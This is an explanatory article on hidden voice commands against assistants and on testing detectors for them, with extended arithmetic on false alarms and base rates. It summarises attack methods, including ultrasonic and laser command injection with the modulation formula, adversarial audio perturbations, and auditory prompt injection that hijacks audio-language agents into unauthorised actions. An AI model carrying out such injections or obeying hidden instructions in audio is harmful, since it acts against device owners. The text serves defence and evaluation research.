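# Detecting adversarial voice commands in assistants: the detectors and how their accuracy is tested

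## What a hidden voice command is and where a detector sits

A voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri or Google Assistant, is software that carries out spoken requests. Assistants run on phones, in cars and on smart speakers, and can play music, place calls, buy goods or unlock a front door, depending on what their owners have connected. Security researchers have shown that assistants also act on hidden commands, which are sounds that an assistant treats as instructions but that people nearby do not hear or do not recognise as instructions. Researchers have also built detectors, programs that examine incoming audio and raise an alarm when it appears to contain a hidden command. Many researchers report accuracy close to 100 per cent, but the value of that figure depends on which attacks they tried, how they delivered the sound and where in the assistant the detector sits.

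### From microphone to action

*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2017) divides an assistant into voice capture, speech recognition and command execution. When someone says "Alexa, open the garage door", a thin membrane inside the microphone flexes with the air pressure, and a circuit turns the movement into a voltage. An amplifier strengthens the voltage, a filter removes frequencies above about 20 kHz (the upper limit of human hearing), and a converter samples the rest, typically 44,100 times a second. Software then discards stretches too quiet to contain speech.

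The assistant does nothing more until the audio contains its wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". Among the products that Zhang and colleagues examined, an Amazon Echo accepted "Alexa" from anyone who said it clearly, while Siri accepted "Hey Siri" only from the person who had trained it. After the wake word, assistants typically accepted the command from any voice. The device sent the audio to the company's servers, where a speech recogniser transcribed it into text.

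*Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) describes a kind of speech recogniser that cuts audio into frames of about 20 milliseconds and reduces each frame to a short list of numbers that captures its dominant frequencies. The recogniser matches those numbers against a model of speech and uses grammar and neighbouring words to rank the candidate sentences. Much of the vulnerability comes from the reduction step, which discards detail that a human listener relies on. Many different recordings yield nearly the same numbers (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019, *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*), so the model can recognise a clear sentence in a clip that a person hears as noise.

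Finally, the assistant matches the text to an operation and launches it, often without any further check. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a garage door that opens this way.

An audio-language model, a large language model that takes sound directly as input, replaces the middle of this chain. Early designs used separate modules to convert speech to text before the language model and text to speech after it. According to *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), this lost acoustic information and added delay, and newer models process the sound themselves. Some convert it into discrete tokens, like the word fragments language models use for text. Others map acoustic features into the same numerical space as words, and a hybrid design does both.

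This affects detection in two ways. First, the model may never produce a transcript, so a detector that reads transcripts would need a separate speech recogniser. Second, a user may give the model a meeting recording along with a spoken request to summarise it, so instructions and material for analysis arrive through the same channel. Some commercial voice agents built on these models can also use outside tools, for instance to search the web or send an email.

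### Four kinds of hidden command

Two distinctions describe an attack: what the attacker can see and how the audio reaches the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's internals, including its learned parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only outputs, such as the transcript that a public speech service returns. An over-the-air attack plays sound through a loudspeaker into the target's microphone, so the signal has to survive echoes, background noise and imperfections in both devices. An over-the-line attack, sometimes called "over-the-wire", feeds the model an audio file.

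Mangled speech is a command that an attacker has processed so that people hear noise but a recogniser still transcribes it. Carlini and colleagues first tried this as a black-box attack. They played three commands over background noise to two phones running Google's recogniser, and paid online workers to transcribe similar clips. The phones interpreted 60 per cent of the mangled commands correctly, against 85 per cent of the normal ones. The workers understood 41 per cent, against 81 per cent. The results varied widely between commands. Mangling cut the workers' understanding of "OK Google" to 22 per cent without reducing the phones' accuracy. But workers understood the mangled "Call 911" 94 per cent of the time, more often than the plain version, so that clip was not a hidden command by the definition above.

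The same team did much better with white-box access to CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser. Sphinx transcribed one such command correctly in 82 of 100 plays from a loudspeaker half a metre away, and only one of 377 worker transcriptions of the white-box commands conveyed the right meaning. However, preparing a single command took 32 hours, and the command was fitted to a particular loudspeaker. Abdullah and colleagues later removed most of this preparation. An attacker using their method needs a general knowledge of audio processing and a recording that the target already transcribes correctly, and can produce a sample in seconds without seeing any model's internals. The method succeeded against all 12 speech and speaker recognition models they tried, seven of them proprietary, though their scenario places the loudspeaker only about a foot from the device.

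A perturbation is a small signal that an attacker adds to an ordinary recording so that a recogniser transcribes something else. The altered recording is called adversarial audio, and a listener still hears the original speech or music, perhaps with faint noise. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) took 100 recorded sentences and picked ten wrong transcriptions for each. They made DeepSpeech, an open recogniser, output the chosen phrase exactly in every case. On average the perturbation was 31 decibels quieter than the speech, which they compare to the difference between background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. The attack also worked on classical music, with a somewhat louder perturbation.

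Carlini and Wagner got that 100 per cent with white-box, over-the-line attacks, without playing their clips through a loudspeaker. Attacks are harder when the clip is played aloud. Protopopov (2026) tried this against a more recent open recogniser in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*. The best clip succeeded in four of ten plays and still sounded like noise in the recording. The test was narrow, with one portable speaker and one laptop microphone, but it is a reason not to assume that over-the-line success rates would hold in a living room.

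Attacks that use ultrasound or light keep the words of a command but change the signal that carries them. Zhang and colleagues shifted spoken commands to frequencies above 20 kHz, which people cannot hear. Microphone circuits do not respond in exact proportion to their input, and this small distortion recreates the original speech inside the device before the filter can remove the ultrasound. The recogniser then receives something close to a normal command. The researchers tested 16 device models, and each of their attacks worked against at least one recognition system. An attacker needs an ultrasonic loudspeaker near the target and must be familiar with that model of device, but does not need to know anything about the recogniser.

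Ultrasonic attacks had a short range. According to Sugawara and colleagues, early ones reached 2 to 175 centimetres, and a later one using an array of 61 loudspeakers reached 7.62 metres. They found that the small microphones in phones and smart speakers also respond to light as if it were sound, and used a laser to send commands down a 110-metre corridor, the longest available to them. Five milliwatts, the power of a laser pointer, was enough for many smart home devices, while phones and tablets needed about 60. The laser works through a closed window, but the attacker needs a clear line of sight to the microphone, careful aim and a device of the same model to study beforehand.

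Auditory prompt injection, the fourth kind, applies to audio-language models. A third party hides instructions in audio that a user's model will process, such as an online video, a voice in a meeting or a file fetched by an automated agent. The user delivers the attack without knowing it. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker, controls the whole input and has little need for stealth. In their injection scenario, the attacker controls only the recording and cannot see the user's request, so the hidden instruction must work whatever the user asks. They assume the attacker has white-box access to the target model or a closely related open model, which many developers make possible by publishing their models. They name one earlier study, in which Bagdasaryan and colleagues demonstrated the idea on two models using noticeable sounds. Their own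 attack, AudioHijack, achieved average success rates of 79 to 96 per cent across 13 models.

### Detection and the other defences

The survey *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) sorts defences into detection and prevention. A detector classifies a piece of audio as an attack or benign. Other defences reduce the harm without classifying the audio, and confusing the two makes published results hard to interpret.

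One alternative to detection is to make the recogniser sturdier, so that hidden commands fail to register. Carlini and colleagues tested a simple version that randomly deletes a fraction of the audio samples before recognition, reasoning that mangled commands are already close to unintelligible to the machine. Deleting 8 per cent of the samples cut correct transcription of mangled commands from 41.7 to 26.6 per cent and lowered accuracy on normal speech by about 1 per cent. Deleting 20 per cent cut correct transcription of mangled commands to 7.5 per cent, but lowered accuracy on normal speech by more than 14 per cent. This defence does not alert anyone to an attack, whether the attack fails or succeeds.

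Another defense is to check who is speaking. Speech recognition is designed to ignore differences between voices and work out the words, whereas speaker recognition uses those differences to identify the speaker. Sugawara's team explain on their project website, Light Commands, that assistants checked the voice only on the wake word, so after a single "OK Google" in the owner's voice they would accept any command that followed. The team could sometimes pass even that check with an online text-to-speech tool. Carlini and colleagues also object that owners will switch the check off if it rejects them too often.

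The assistant can also alert the user or ask for confirmation. A beep or a flashing light is easy to add, but it helps only when someone is present, pays attention and can undo the action. A spoken confirmation is stronger if an attacker cannot supply it, but a fixed "yes" is as easy to hide as the original command. Carlini and colleagues considered audio puzzles like those websites use to exclude bots, but found that Google's recogniser perfectly transcribed more than half of one provider's puzzles and more than two-thirds of another's. The Light Commands team suggest a simple random question, which works as long as the attacker cannot overhear it.

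These defences work well alongside a detector, and asking the user to confirm may be the best response to an alarm. But asking about every purchase is not detection, even if it stops 95 per cent of attacks.

### Hard cases

Whether a command counts as hidden depends on what people perceive, so some familiar incidents do not qualify. In June 2014 an actor in a Microsoft television commercial gave a voice command to an Xbox, and consoles in viewers' living rooms responded. In January 2017 a news presenter quoted a child who had ordered a dollhouse through Alexa, and Alexa devices in viewers' homes treated the quotation as an order. Everyone in the room could hear and understand the words, so these commands were unwanted and accidental but not hidden. A detector that looks for mangling or perturbations should pass them because the audio is ordinary speech, but one that checks whether a live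 person is speaking should flag them.

Whether a replayed recording of the owner is a hidden command depends on whether a person standing nearby would understand it. Played through an ordinary loudspeaker, the recording is plain speech, though it may well pass a speaker check because the voice is the owner's. Shifted onto ultrasound, the same recording becomes a hidden command with identical words. An ordinary replay is still not hidden when nobody is home. It is more useful to treat hiddenness as a property of the sound, because otherwise the same clip would change category whenever someone left the room.

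The third case is a device that responds to its own loudspeaker. *Alexa Versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) found that an Amazon Echo would carry out commands in audio it was playing from a radio stream or a phone connected by Bluetooth, so the attack needed no other loudspeaker in the room. Hidden commands had a low success rate, so the researchers used ordinary synthetic speech, which anyone present could understand. The attack still went undetected and kept working in most cases when they tested it in three volunteer households. People do not always notice commands they can hear, so a detector that covers only hidden commands does not protect against this attack.

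### Verdict, timing and alarm

A detector of hidden commands therefore checks for signs of an attack, not for malicious intent. A malicious order shouted through an open window is plain speech, so it would not show these signs: traces of ultrasound or laser light from the microphone, a signal unlike natural speech, a transcript that changes when the audio changes slightly, or odd behaviour inside the model. Most detectors reduce this evidence to a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold.

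In a conventional assistant, the detector has to reach a verdict after the request ends and before the assistant acts, because a door unlocked by a hidden command stays unlocked until somebody notices. Carlini and colleagues run their classifier, which sorts audio into normal and mangled, as a last step after recognition. A detector could also run during recognition, which would hide some of the delay. Voice chat with an audio-language model leaves less time for detection, since some of these models take in audio and respond at the same time. Uploaded recordings are easier to check because software can scan the whole file before the model receives it.

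The simplest response to an alarm is to drop the command, as Carlini and colleagues propose. After a false alarm, the user then has to repeat the request, a small annoyance that grows if it happens daily. The assistant could instead ask for confirmation, or refuse only actions that are costly or hard to reverse. Sugawara and colleagues note, however, that an attacker with a line of sight to a smart speaker can usually see from its lights whether a command went through, and can try again if it didn't.

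### Attacks outside the laboratory

There is little evidence of criminal use. On the Light Commands website, the researchers say they had seen no sign of malicious use "so far". The statement is undated but was still there in August 2026, and it covers only laser attacks. Li and colleagues write of "huge economic losses" from the security and privacy problems of voice assistants, but they call the threats they list, such as fraudulent bank transfers, plausible and cite no incidents of them. The attacks described above are researchers' own demonstrations. Esposito and colleagues used volunteers' homes. Chen and colleagues induced commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft to take unauthorised actions, and reported the flaws to both companies.

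Such attacks may still be happening unnoticed, because a victim hears nothing, or only noise, and the assistant's record of a successful hidden command would look much like its record of an ordinary request. As of October 2026, there is no reliable public figure for how often assistants receive hidden commands, so there is also none for how many false alarms a detector would raise for each real attack it caught.

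## What a detection accuracy figure measures

Researchers test a detector by running it on a set of attacks and a set of benign recordings, then summarizing its mistakes in one or two figures, commonly accuracy or AUC. Both figures poorly predict how the detector would behave in a home, where attacks are rare and the owner has to deal with every false alarm.

### From counts to rates

Suppose a team tests a detector on 200 attacks and 200 benign commands. The detector scores each clip between 0 and 1, and the table shows invented results for four thresholds.

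| Threshold | Attacks flagged (of 200) | Benign commands flagged (of 200) | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 180 | 2 | 94.5% | 98.9% |
| 0.6 | 190 | 4 | 96.5% | 97.9% |
| 0.4 | 192 | 8 | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| 0.2 | 196 | 40 | 89.0% | 83.1% |

At a threshold of 0.6 the detector flags 190 of the 200 attacks, so its true positive rate, also called recall, is 95 per cent. It also flags 4 of the 200 benign commands, a false positive rate of 2 per cent. Accuracy is the share of all clips that the detector classifies correctly, here 190 attacks plus 196 benign commands out of 400. Precision is the share of flagged clips that are attacks, here 190 out of 194.

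Every row describes the same detector at a different threshold, and changing the threshold moves its accuracy from 89.0 to 96.5 per cent. A team that picks the threshold after seeing the results will naturally publish the higher number.

The equal error rate removes that choice by using the threshold where the two kinds of mistake are equally frequent. In the table this happens at 0.4, where the detector misses 8 of 200 attacks and flags 8 of 200 benign commands, so the equal error rate is 4 per cent. AUC uses every threshold. It is the area under the line that joins the points when the true positive rate is plotted against the false positive rate for each row, with two points added for a detector that never raises an alarm and one that always does. Here the area is 0.98. AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen attack has a higher score than a randomly chosen clean sample, which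 is how *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026), a study of attacks on a surgical robot, defines it.

About four-fifths of that 0.98 comes from thresholds at which the detector would flag more than a fifth of benign commands, which is too many false alarms for a practical assistant.

Accuracy and precision also depend on the mix of adversarial and benign clips. Suppose the team tests 20,000 benign commands instead of 200 and the detector, still at 0.6, makes mistakes at the same rates. It raises 400 false alarms and 190 correct ones, so precision drops from 97.9 to 32.2 per cent. Accuracy rises to 98.0 per cent because most clips are benign and the detector passes most benign clips. A detector that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 99.0 per cent.

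Tests with equal numbers of attacks and benign clips are easy to find in this field. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) compares four ways of detecting adversarial audio on 200 attacks and 200 benign clips in English, and on 100 of each in German. It reports AUC, which does not depend on the ratio of attacks to benign clips. Accuracy or precision from such a test would describe performance when half of all commands are attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for AI agents acting on planted instructions. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the mixed test sets, and none of the eleven evaluations varied that share to measure its effect.

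### Same AUC, different protection

Two more invented detectors make different kinds of error. Detector A scores 98 per cent of attacks above every benign command and the other 2 per cent below every benign command. Detector B scores 98 per cent of benign commands below every attack and the other 2 per cent above every attack. That 2 per cent might be commands spoken over a running tap, or by someone with an unusual voice.

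Detectors A and B both have an AUC of 0.98 and an equal error rate of 2 per cent. With a well-chosen threshold, both reach 99 per cent accuracy on a test set that is half attacks and half benign commands. If the assistant can tolerate only one false alarm per thousand benign commands, detector A still catches 98 per cent of attacks, but detector B catches none because its threshold has to be set among the scores of the few highest-scoring benign commands, and every attack scores lower than that.

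Real detectors show less extreme versions of this. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors that read a language model's internal activity to spot jailbreaks in text. On one model and one family of attacks, the detectors MTK and GradSafe had AUCs of 0.942 and 0.957. With thresholds set for a false positive rate of 5 per cent, MTK caught 11.4 per cent of the attacks and GradSafe 81.2 per cent. At 1 per cent, neither caught any. MTK's result was also very sensitive to the threshold. At a measured false positive rate of 5.4 per cent it caught 11.4 per cent of these attacks, and at 7.6 per cent it caught all of them. Across four models and twelve families, none of the detectors that used internal activity caught more than 41.6 per cent of attacks on average at the 1 per cent setting, though average AUC reached 0.962.

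Security researchers have criticised this for some time. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, studied methods for guessing whether a record was in a model's training data. Researchers score these methods in the same way as detectors. One simple method was right 60 per cent of the time on a balanced test, but its true positive rate was zero at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. They recommend publishing the true positive rate at a fixed, very low false positive rate, such as 0.1 or 0.001 per cent. According to *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023), anti-virus vendors already favour this kind of measure. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) makes a milder recommendation, to keep AUC but compute it only over false positive rates that users could tolerate.

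### When attacks are rare

How low the false positive rate must be depends on the base rate, the share of all commands that are attacks. There is no public figure for voice assistants, so this example assumes one attack per million commands. It also assumes a detector with a true positive rate of 99 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, which most people would call 99 per cent accurate.

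If one command in a million is an attack, the detector almost certainly flags it, but it also flags about 10,000 benign commands, or 1% of them. A household that gives 30 commands a day would get a false alarm about every three days, or 110 a year, and would face an actual attack about once in 91 years.

These figures are averages. If all the false alarms fell on one home in a hundred, perhaps because of an accent or a noisy room, the people there could not use their assistant, while the other 99 homes would never notice the detector.

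With b for the base rate, t for the true positive rate and f for the false positive rate, the general formula is:

precision = b × t / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

Half the alarms are real when true and false alarms are equally common, which gives f = b × t / (1 − b). If the base rate b is one in a million and the true positive rate t is 99 per cent, the false positive rate f is 0.99 in a million. As a rule of thumb, then, the false positive rate has to be about as small as the base rate for half the alarms to be real. Improving t hardly helps, because even a detector that caught every attack would need a false positive rate of about one in a million.

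Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy, and Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied it to software that watches computers for break-ins. He starts with a medical test that is right 99 per cent of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill. He then imagines a small office network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. A detector that flagged all 20 would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false positive rate, cutting the true positive rate to 70 per cent lowers that share only to 58 per cent, so he concludes that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit what such a system can do.

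Axelsson compared this requirement with published results and found that several detectors had false positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high. Detectors that looked for unusual behaviour did worst, while some that looked for known attack patterns came close to the requirement. More than two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) put most machine-learning intrusion detectors at around one false alarm per hundred benign events, and rare exceptions at one per thousand.

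Detectors for language models also raise more false alarms than real ones, even when attacks are far more common than one in a million. When Abbasi's team assumed that 2 per cent of sessions were hijacked, a detector with an AUC of 0.879 raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained a detector of malicious text prompts that scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Its precision was 89.3 per cent when one prompt in ten was an attack, but 7.0 per cent when one in a thousand was, which is about 13 false alarms per real one. At one attack in a million, the same detector would raise about 13,000 false alarms per real one.

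All of these figures also depend on what counts as one decision. The robot study scores the signal in windows of 227 milliseconds, which makes 15,850 decisions an hour, so a false positive rate of 1 per cent would mean about 160 false alarms an hour. A detector that checked an assistant's microphone continuously at that pace would make about 380,000 decisions a day, compared with 30 for one that runs only when somebody gives a command. A false positive rate published "per clip" or "per window" therefore has to be converted into alarms per day before anyone can judge it.

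### What a small test can show

A detector that catches all 100 attacks in a test could still have a true miss rate well above zero. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all 100 is (1 − m) to the power of 100, which is about 5 per cent when m is 3 per cent. The test therefore rules out miss rates above about 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. For a test with no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

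A miss rate of 3 per cent may be acceptable, but the acceptable false alarm rate is much lower, so showing that a detector meets it takes a much larger test. By the same shortcut, a detector that raises no alarm on 200 benign clips has shown only that its false alarm rate is probably below 1.5 per cent. At 1.5 per cent, the household above would get a false alarm about every two days. To show a rate below one in a million, a team would need to test about three million benign commands without a false alarm, or about 4.7 million if there was one.

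The table combines this with the earlier arithmetic, again assuming one attack per million commands and a true positive rate of 99 per cent.

| False positive rate | False alarms per real alarm | One household's false alarms | Benign commands without an alarm needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 10,000 | every 3 days | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 | every 33 days | 3,000 |
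| 1 in 10,000 | about 100 | every 11 months | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 | every 91 years | 3,000,000 |

Most academic groups cannot collect three million commands, but a company that sells assistants can. A hundred thousand homes, each giving 30 commands a day, produce that many daily. The company would still have to investigate each alarm, since about three of the commands would be real attacks at the assumed base rate.

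The shortcut also assumes that the clips are independent of one another and resemble those the detector will process later. Ten recordings of the same sentence by the same speaker provide much less evidence than ten recordings of different people. Tehabsim and colleagues faced this problem with the attack family that MTK mostly missed. Its prompts all contained the same underlying request and differed mainly in the text added at the end, so the researchers built a further 850 attacks from different requests to check the result. The result held, which the original set alone could not have shown. Attackers may also use methods unlike those in the test set, so the 3 per cent limit applies only to attacks like the ones the researchers tried.

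### Setting the threshold beforehand

A deployed detector needs its threshold set before the first attack arrives. Researchers often set it afterwards, using the test data, which makes the detector look more accurate than it would be in use. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of detectors that look for instructions planted in text, sets the threshold for a 1 per cent false positive rate on the same benign examples it uses for testing, and notes that a working system would have to choose its threshold in advance.

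The usual way to choose a threshold in advance is to score a batch of benign examples and, for a false positive rate of 5 per cent, set the threshold so that 5 per cent of them score above it. Tehabsim and colleagues did this with 200 tidy, purpose-written prompts, then ran the detectors on prompts that real users had typed. MTK's false positive rate was between 11.6 and 27.2 per cent, depending on the model. Chance variation in a batch of 200 would explain a rate of up to about 9 per cent, so most of the gap came from the difference between tidy prompts and real ones. A voice detector whose threshold is set using sentences read aloud in a quiet room could easily exceed its intended false positive rate for the same reason.

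A batch of 200 is also far too small to set the thresholds that an assistant needs, because the lowest nonzero false positive rate it can measure is one in 200. To set a threshold directly at a rate of one in a million, a company would need scores for several million benign commands, and the threshold would still depend on the few most unusual ones.

A company also cannot copy a threshold from somebody else's paper. When Shire and Kim trained the same detector five times, changing only the random starting point, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. The five copies performed about equally well, but a threshold suited to one could be badly wrong for another.

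In a neighbouring field, the ASVspoof contests for detectors of synthetic speech have changed their scoring because of these problems. Until recently, the organisers ranked entries in the speech-deepfake task by equal error rate. *t-DCF* (2018) had already argued that this measure suits telephone banking badly, because nearly every caller is genuine. For the fifth contest, *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with a weighted sum of the two error rates. The weights assume that 5 per cent of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting genuine speech, so a percentage point of genuine speech rejected adds 1.9 times as much to the score as a percentage point of fakes accepted. The paper reports the score both at the best threshold chosen with knowledge of the answers and at a threshold fixed beforehand, so a reader can see how much worse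 an entry does when its threshold must be set in advance.

For an assistant that receives one attack per million commands, the same formula weights a percentage point of false alarms 100,000 times as heavily as a percentage point of missed attacks. The two would count about equally only if missing an attack were about a million times as bad as a false alarm. That is conceivable if the attack opens the front door and the false alarm delays the owner by a few seconds.

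### When an alarm costs little

The best argument against taking the base-rate arithmetic too gloomily is that the assistant can ask its owner to confirm a flagged command. This takes much less time than the case Axelsson had in mind, where a security officer must investigate each alarm. If confirming takes five seconds and the false positive rate is 1 per cent, the household spends about nine minutes a year answering 110 needless questions. Many owners probably lose more time than that to commands their assistant mishears.

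The time spent answering confirmation questions has to be weighed against the harm they prevent. At one attack per million commands, the household answers about 10,000 questions, which takes 14 hours, for every attack that the detector catches. That is worthwhile if the attack would have let in a burglar, but not if it would have played a song. If attacks were a hundred times more common, the household would spend about eight minutes per attack caught, and few people would object. Whether the questions are worthwhile therefore depends on the base rate of attacks as well as the harm they would do.

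An owner who has said "yes" to 10,000 questions may also stop paying attention and approve a real attack without thinking. Axelsson cites research on operators in power stations and factories, and infers that most of them would lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings were false. He notes that nobody had run such experiments for computer intrusions. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive when most are false, but ignoring them makes the detector useless.

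However, the owner has a clue that a plant operator lacks, because the assistant asks about something the owner just requested after a false alarm, but about something nobody in the room requested after a hidden command. The second question ought to sound odd even to someone who has stopped listening carefully. If nobody is home, the question goes unanswered and the assistant can drop the command, unless the attacker can also supply the "yes".

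There are far fewer false alarms if the assistant asks for confirmation only before actions that could do harm. If one command in twenty unlocks, buys or sends something, a cautious assistant without a detector would ask about all of these, roughly 550 times a year. With a detector that has a 1 per cent false positive rate, it would ask five or six times a year and would let through one attack in a hundred. Attackers presumably prefer these commands, and if all attacks fall among them, there are about 500 false alarms for each real one instead of 10,000.

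None of this helps when a person at the company has to respond. Ten million homes like the one above would give 300 million commands a day, 300 of them attacks. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the company's security team would receive three million false alarms a day and 297 real ones. At one in a million, it would receive about 600 alarms a day, half of them real, which a small team could review.

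## Detectors that check the physical source of a sound

One group of detectors ignores the words of a command and looks for signs of what produced the sound. Some check whether the command reached the microphone as ultrasound or laser light, and others check whether it came from a loudspeaker or a live mouth. Most of their designers report figures around 99 per cent, but two of these detectors, EarArray and Void, flagged only 81 to 90 per cent of attacks in their hardest tests.

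### How ultrasound turns into speech inside a microphone

The distortion that recreates speech from ultrasound arises because microphones and amplifiers add a little of the square of their input to the output. Zhang and colleagues, the team behind DolphinAttack, describe this with a short formula, in which s is the incoming sound, A the ordinary amplification and B the much weaker amplification of the square:

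output = A × s + B × s²

The attacker starts with a spoken command, v, and uses it to vary the strength of a steady ultrasonic tone (the carrier) of frequency F. The sound in the air is then:

s = (1 + v) × cos(2πFt)

All of its energy lies near F, so nobody hears it. The A × s part of the output also lies near F, and the microphone's filter removes it. The squared part splits in two, because the square of a cosine equals one half plus half a cosine at twice the frequency:

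s² = ½(1 + v)² + ½(1 + v)² × cos(4πFt)

The filter removes the term near 2F. The other term no longer contains the carrier, so it passes through, and the software receives:

recording = ½B × (1 + 2v + v²)

In the sum 1 + 2v + v², the 1 is a constant, 2v is the attacker's command at ordinary speech frequencies, and v² is a weaker by-product that rarely stops a recogniser from transcribing the command. The team confirmed the principle in a bench test, where a 2 kHz tone put on a 20 kHz carrier appeared in the output of both types of microphone they tried.

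Because the command arrives through the squared term, halving the amplitude of the ultrasound cuts the recovered speech to a quarter, so the attack fades quickly with distance. Turning up the power makes the loudspeaker emit an audible copy of the command, because loudspeakers distort sound in the same way as microphones. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, avoided this by dividing the command's frequencies among the small loudspeakers of the 61-piece array that reached 7.62 metres, which kept the leaked sound below the threshold of hearing.

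The v² term gives the attack away. Speech consists of a fundamental tone, above 50 Hz, and overtones at multiples of it. For a single tone of strength a and frequency f, the square is:

v² = ½a² + ½a² × cos(4πft)

The first part, ½a², rises and falls with the loudness of the voice, which changes slowly, so it shows up as a weak signal below about 20 Hz, where live speech has almost no energy. Because v² is never negative, it also pushes the waveform upwards, so the positive peaks of the recording tend to be larger than the negative ones.

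The ultrasound would be better evidence than the traces it leaves in the recording. Roy and colleagues point out that one extra microphone that picks up ultrasound would be enough to detect it, but ordinary devices filter it out before the audio reaches any software. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a circuit ahead of the filter to detect speech on an ultrasonic carrier and subtract it. They also found that the iPhone 6 Plus resisted their attack well, so a better choice of microphone may remove much of the problem in new products. On devices already in people's homes, software has to rely on the traces.

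### Traces in a single recording

DolphinAttack found that commands recovered from ultrasound differed from the originals between 500 and 1,000 Hz. The paper used 15 features of each recording to train a support vector machine, a standard classifier that finds a boundary between two groups of examples. The data were 12 synthetic voices saying "Hey Siri", each recorded once as ordinary sound and once through ultrasound. After training on 10 of these 24 clips, the classifier correctly identified all seven attacks and all seven benign clips in the other 14.

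A detector that misses a third of attacks would still catch seven out of seven about one time in 17. The test also used only one phrase and included no live speech or attempts to evade the classifier. The researchers presented it as a feasibility check, and it supports no stronger conclusion.

Roy and colleagues built a more careful detector, LipRead, which analyzes sound below 50 Hz. The energy in that band is not enough to identify an attack, because fans, air conditioners and wind also produce it, and an attacker can turn the volume down. LipRead therefore also measures how closely the low-frequency power rises and falls with the power around the voice's fundamental frequency. This correlation is weak in live speech, where the low band is mostly unrelated noise. The third feature is the waveform's asymmetry, measured as the ratio of its largest positive to its largest negative peaks. The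 researchers set a single boundary between attack and benign sound for all devices and users.

They recorded five hours of human commands and seven hours of ultrasonic attacks on Samsung Galaxy S6 phones and separate microphone chips, with attacks from up to about 9 metres away. In a home with little background noise, precision and recall both averaged 99 per cent. Across all attacks, precision was 97 per cent and recall 98 per cent. If attack and benign clips were in the same ratio as the hours recorded, these figures imply a false positive rate between 1 and 4 per cent. The household with 30 commands a day would get a false alarm every two or three days at the lower rate and about once a day at the higher one. With loud background noise, precision dropped slightly and recall stayed close to 100 per cent.

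LipRead's designers also tried to evade their own detector. An attacker could try to cancel the rumble by playing its exact opposite through an ordinary loudspeaker, but would need to know precisely how the room alters both the low sound and the ultrasound. Adding noise to the rumble is easier and weakens the correlation, but it makes the low band louder, which is another sign of an attack. The team made 4,000 attempts to avoid this trade-off, 3,500 with random noise and 500 with more deliberate distortions, and kept only commands that the device still obeyed. Some were so close to live speech that the team added lopsidedness as a third feature. In a further test with four kinds of injected noise, accuracy stayed above 99 per cent.

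They tried and failed to prove mathematically that no attack could get through. *EarArray* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2021), which has the same lead author as DolphinAttack, reports a 2019 demonstration by He and colleagues that an attacker can conceal all three features. Its own measurements also found lopsidedness on a Samsung Galaxy S6 Edge+ but not on an iPhone 4S or iPhone SE. A single boundary for all devices may therefore be wrong for some of them.

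One way to handle differences between microphones is to train a detector only on benign audio and flag whatever does not resemble it. This avoids having to collect attack examples from every phone model. It will probably cause more false alarms, though, because a cough, an unusual accent or audio from a cheap headset also differs from the training data.

### Comparing several microphones

EarArray detects ultrasonic commands from the way sound travels around a device, which varies less between microphone models than distortion does. A 500 Hz sound has a wavelength of about 70 centimetres and bends round a smart speaker 10 centimetres wide, so all the speaker's microphones record it at a similar level. At 25 kHz the wavelength is 1.4 centimetres and the device blocks much of the sound, so microphones facing the attacker receive strong ultrasound and those behind receive very little. Each microphone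 turns the ultrasound into speech separately, so the recovered command is loud in some channels and faint in others, even though it has the same frequencies as normal speech.

The detector measures the power between 50 and 2,000 Hz in each channel. A support vector machine then classifies the sound using the range and standard deviation of those values, plus the correlation between the spectra of the two channels that differ most in power. The loudest channel shows roughly which direction the attack came from.

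The researchers could not access the separate microphone channels on commercial devices, so they built a cylinder with five microphones, one on top and four around the side, and a phone-sized box with three. They recorded 25 volunteers, all in their twenties, saying five commands, which gave 500 voice samples. A portable loudspeaker played the benign versions, and ultrasonic arrays at 25, 32 and 40 kHz played the attacks, from 30 centimetres to 3 metres away. Accuracy was about 99 per cent on the cylinder and above 96.8 per cent on the phone-sized box, which the team tested at 90 centimetres. Distance made no obvious difference to accuracy.

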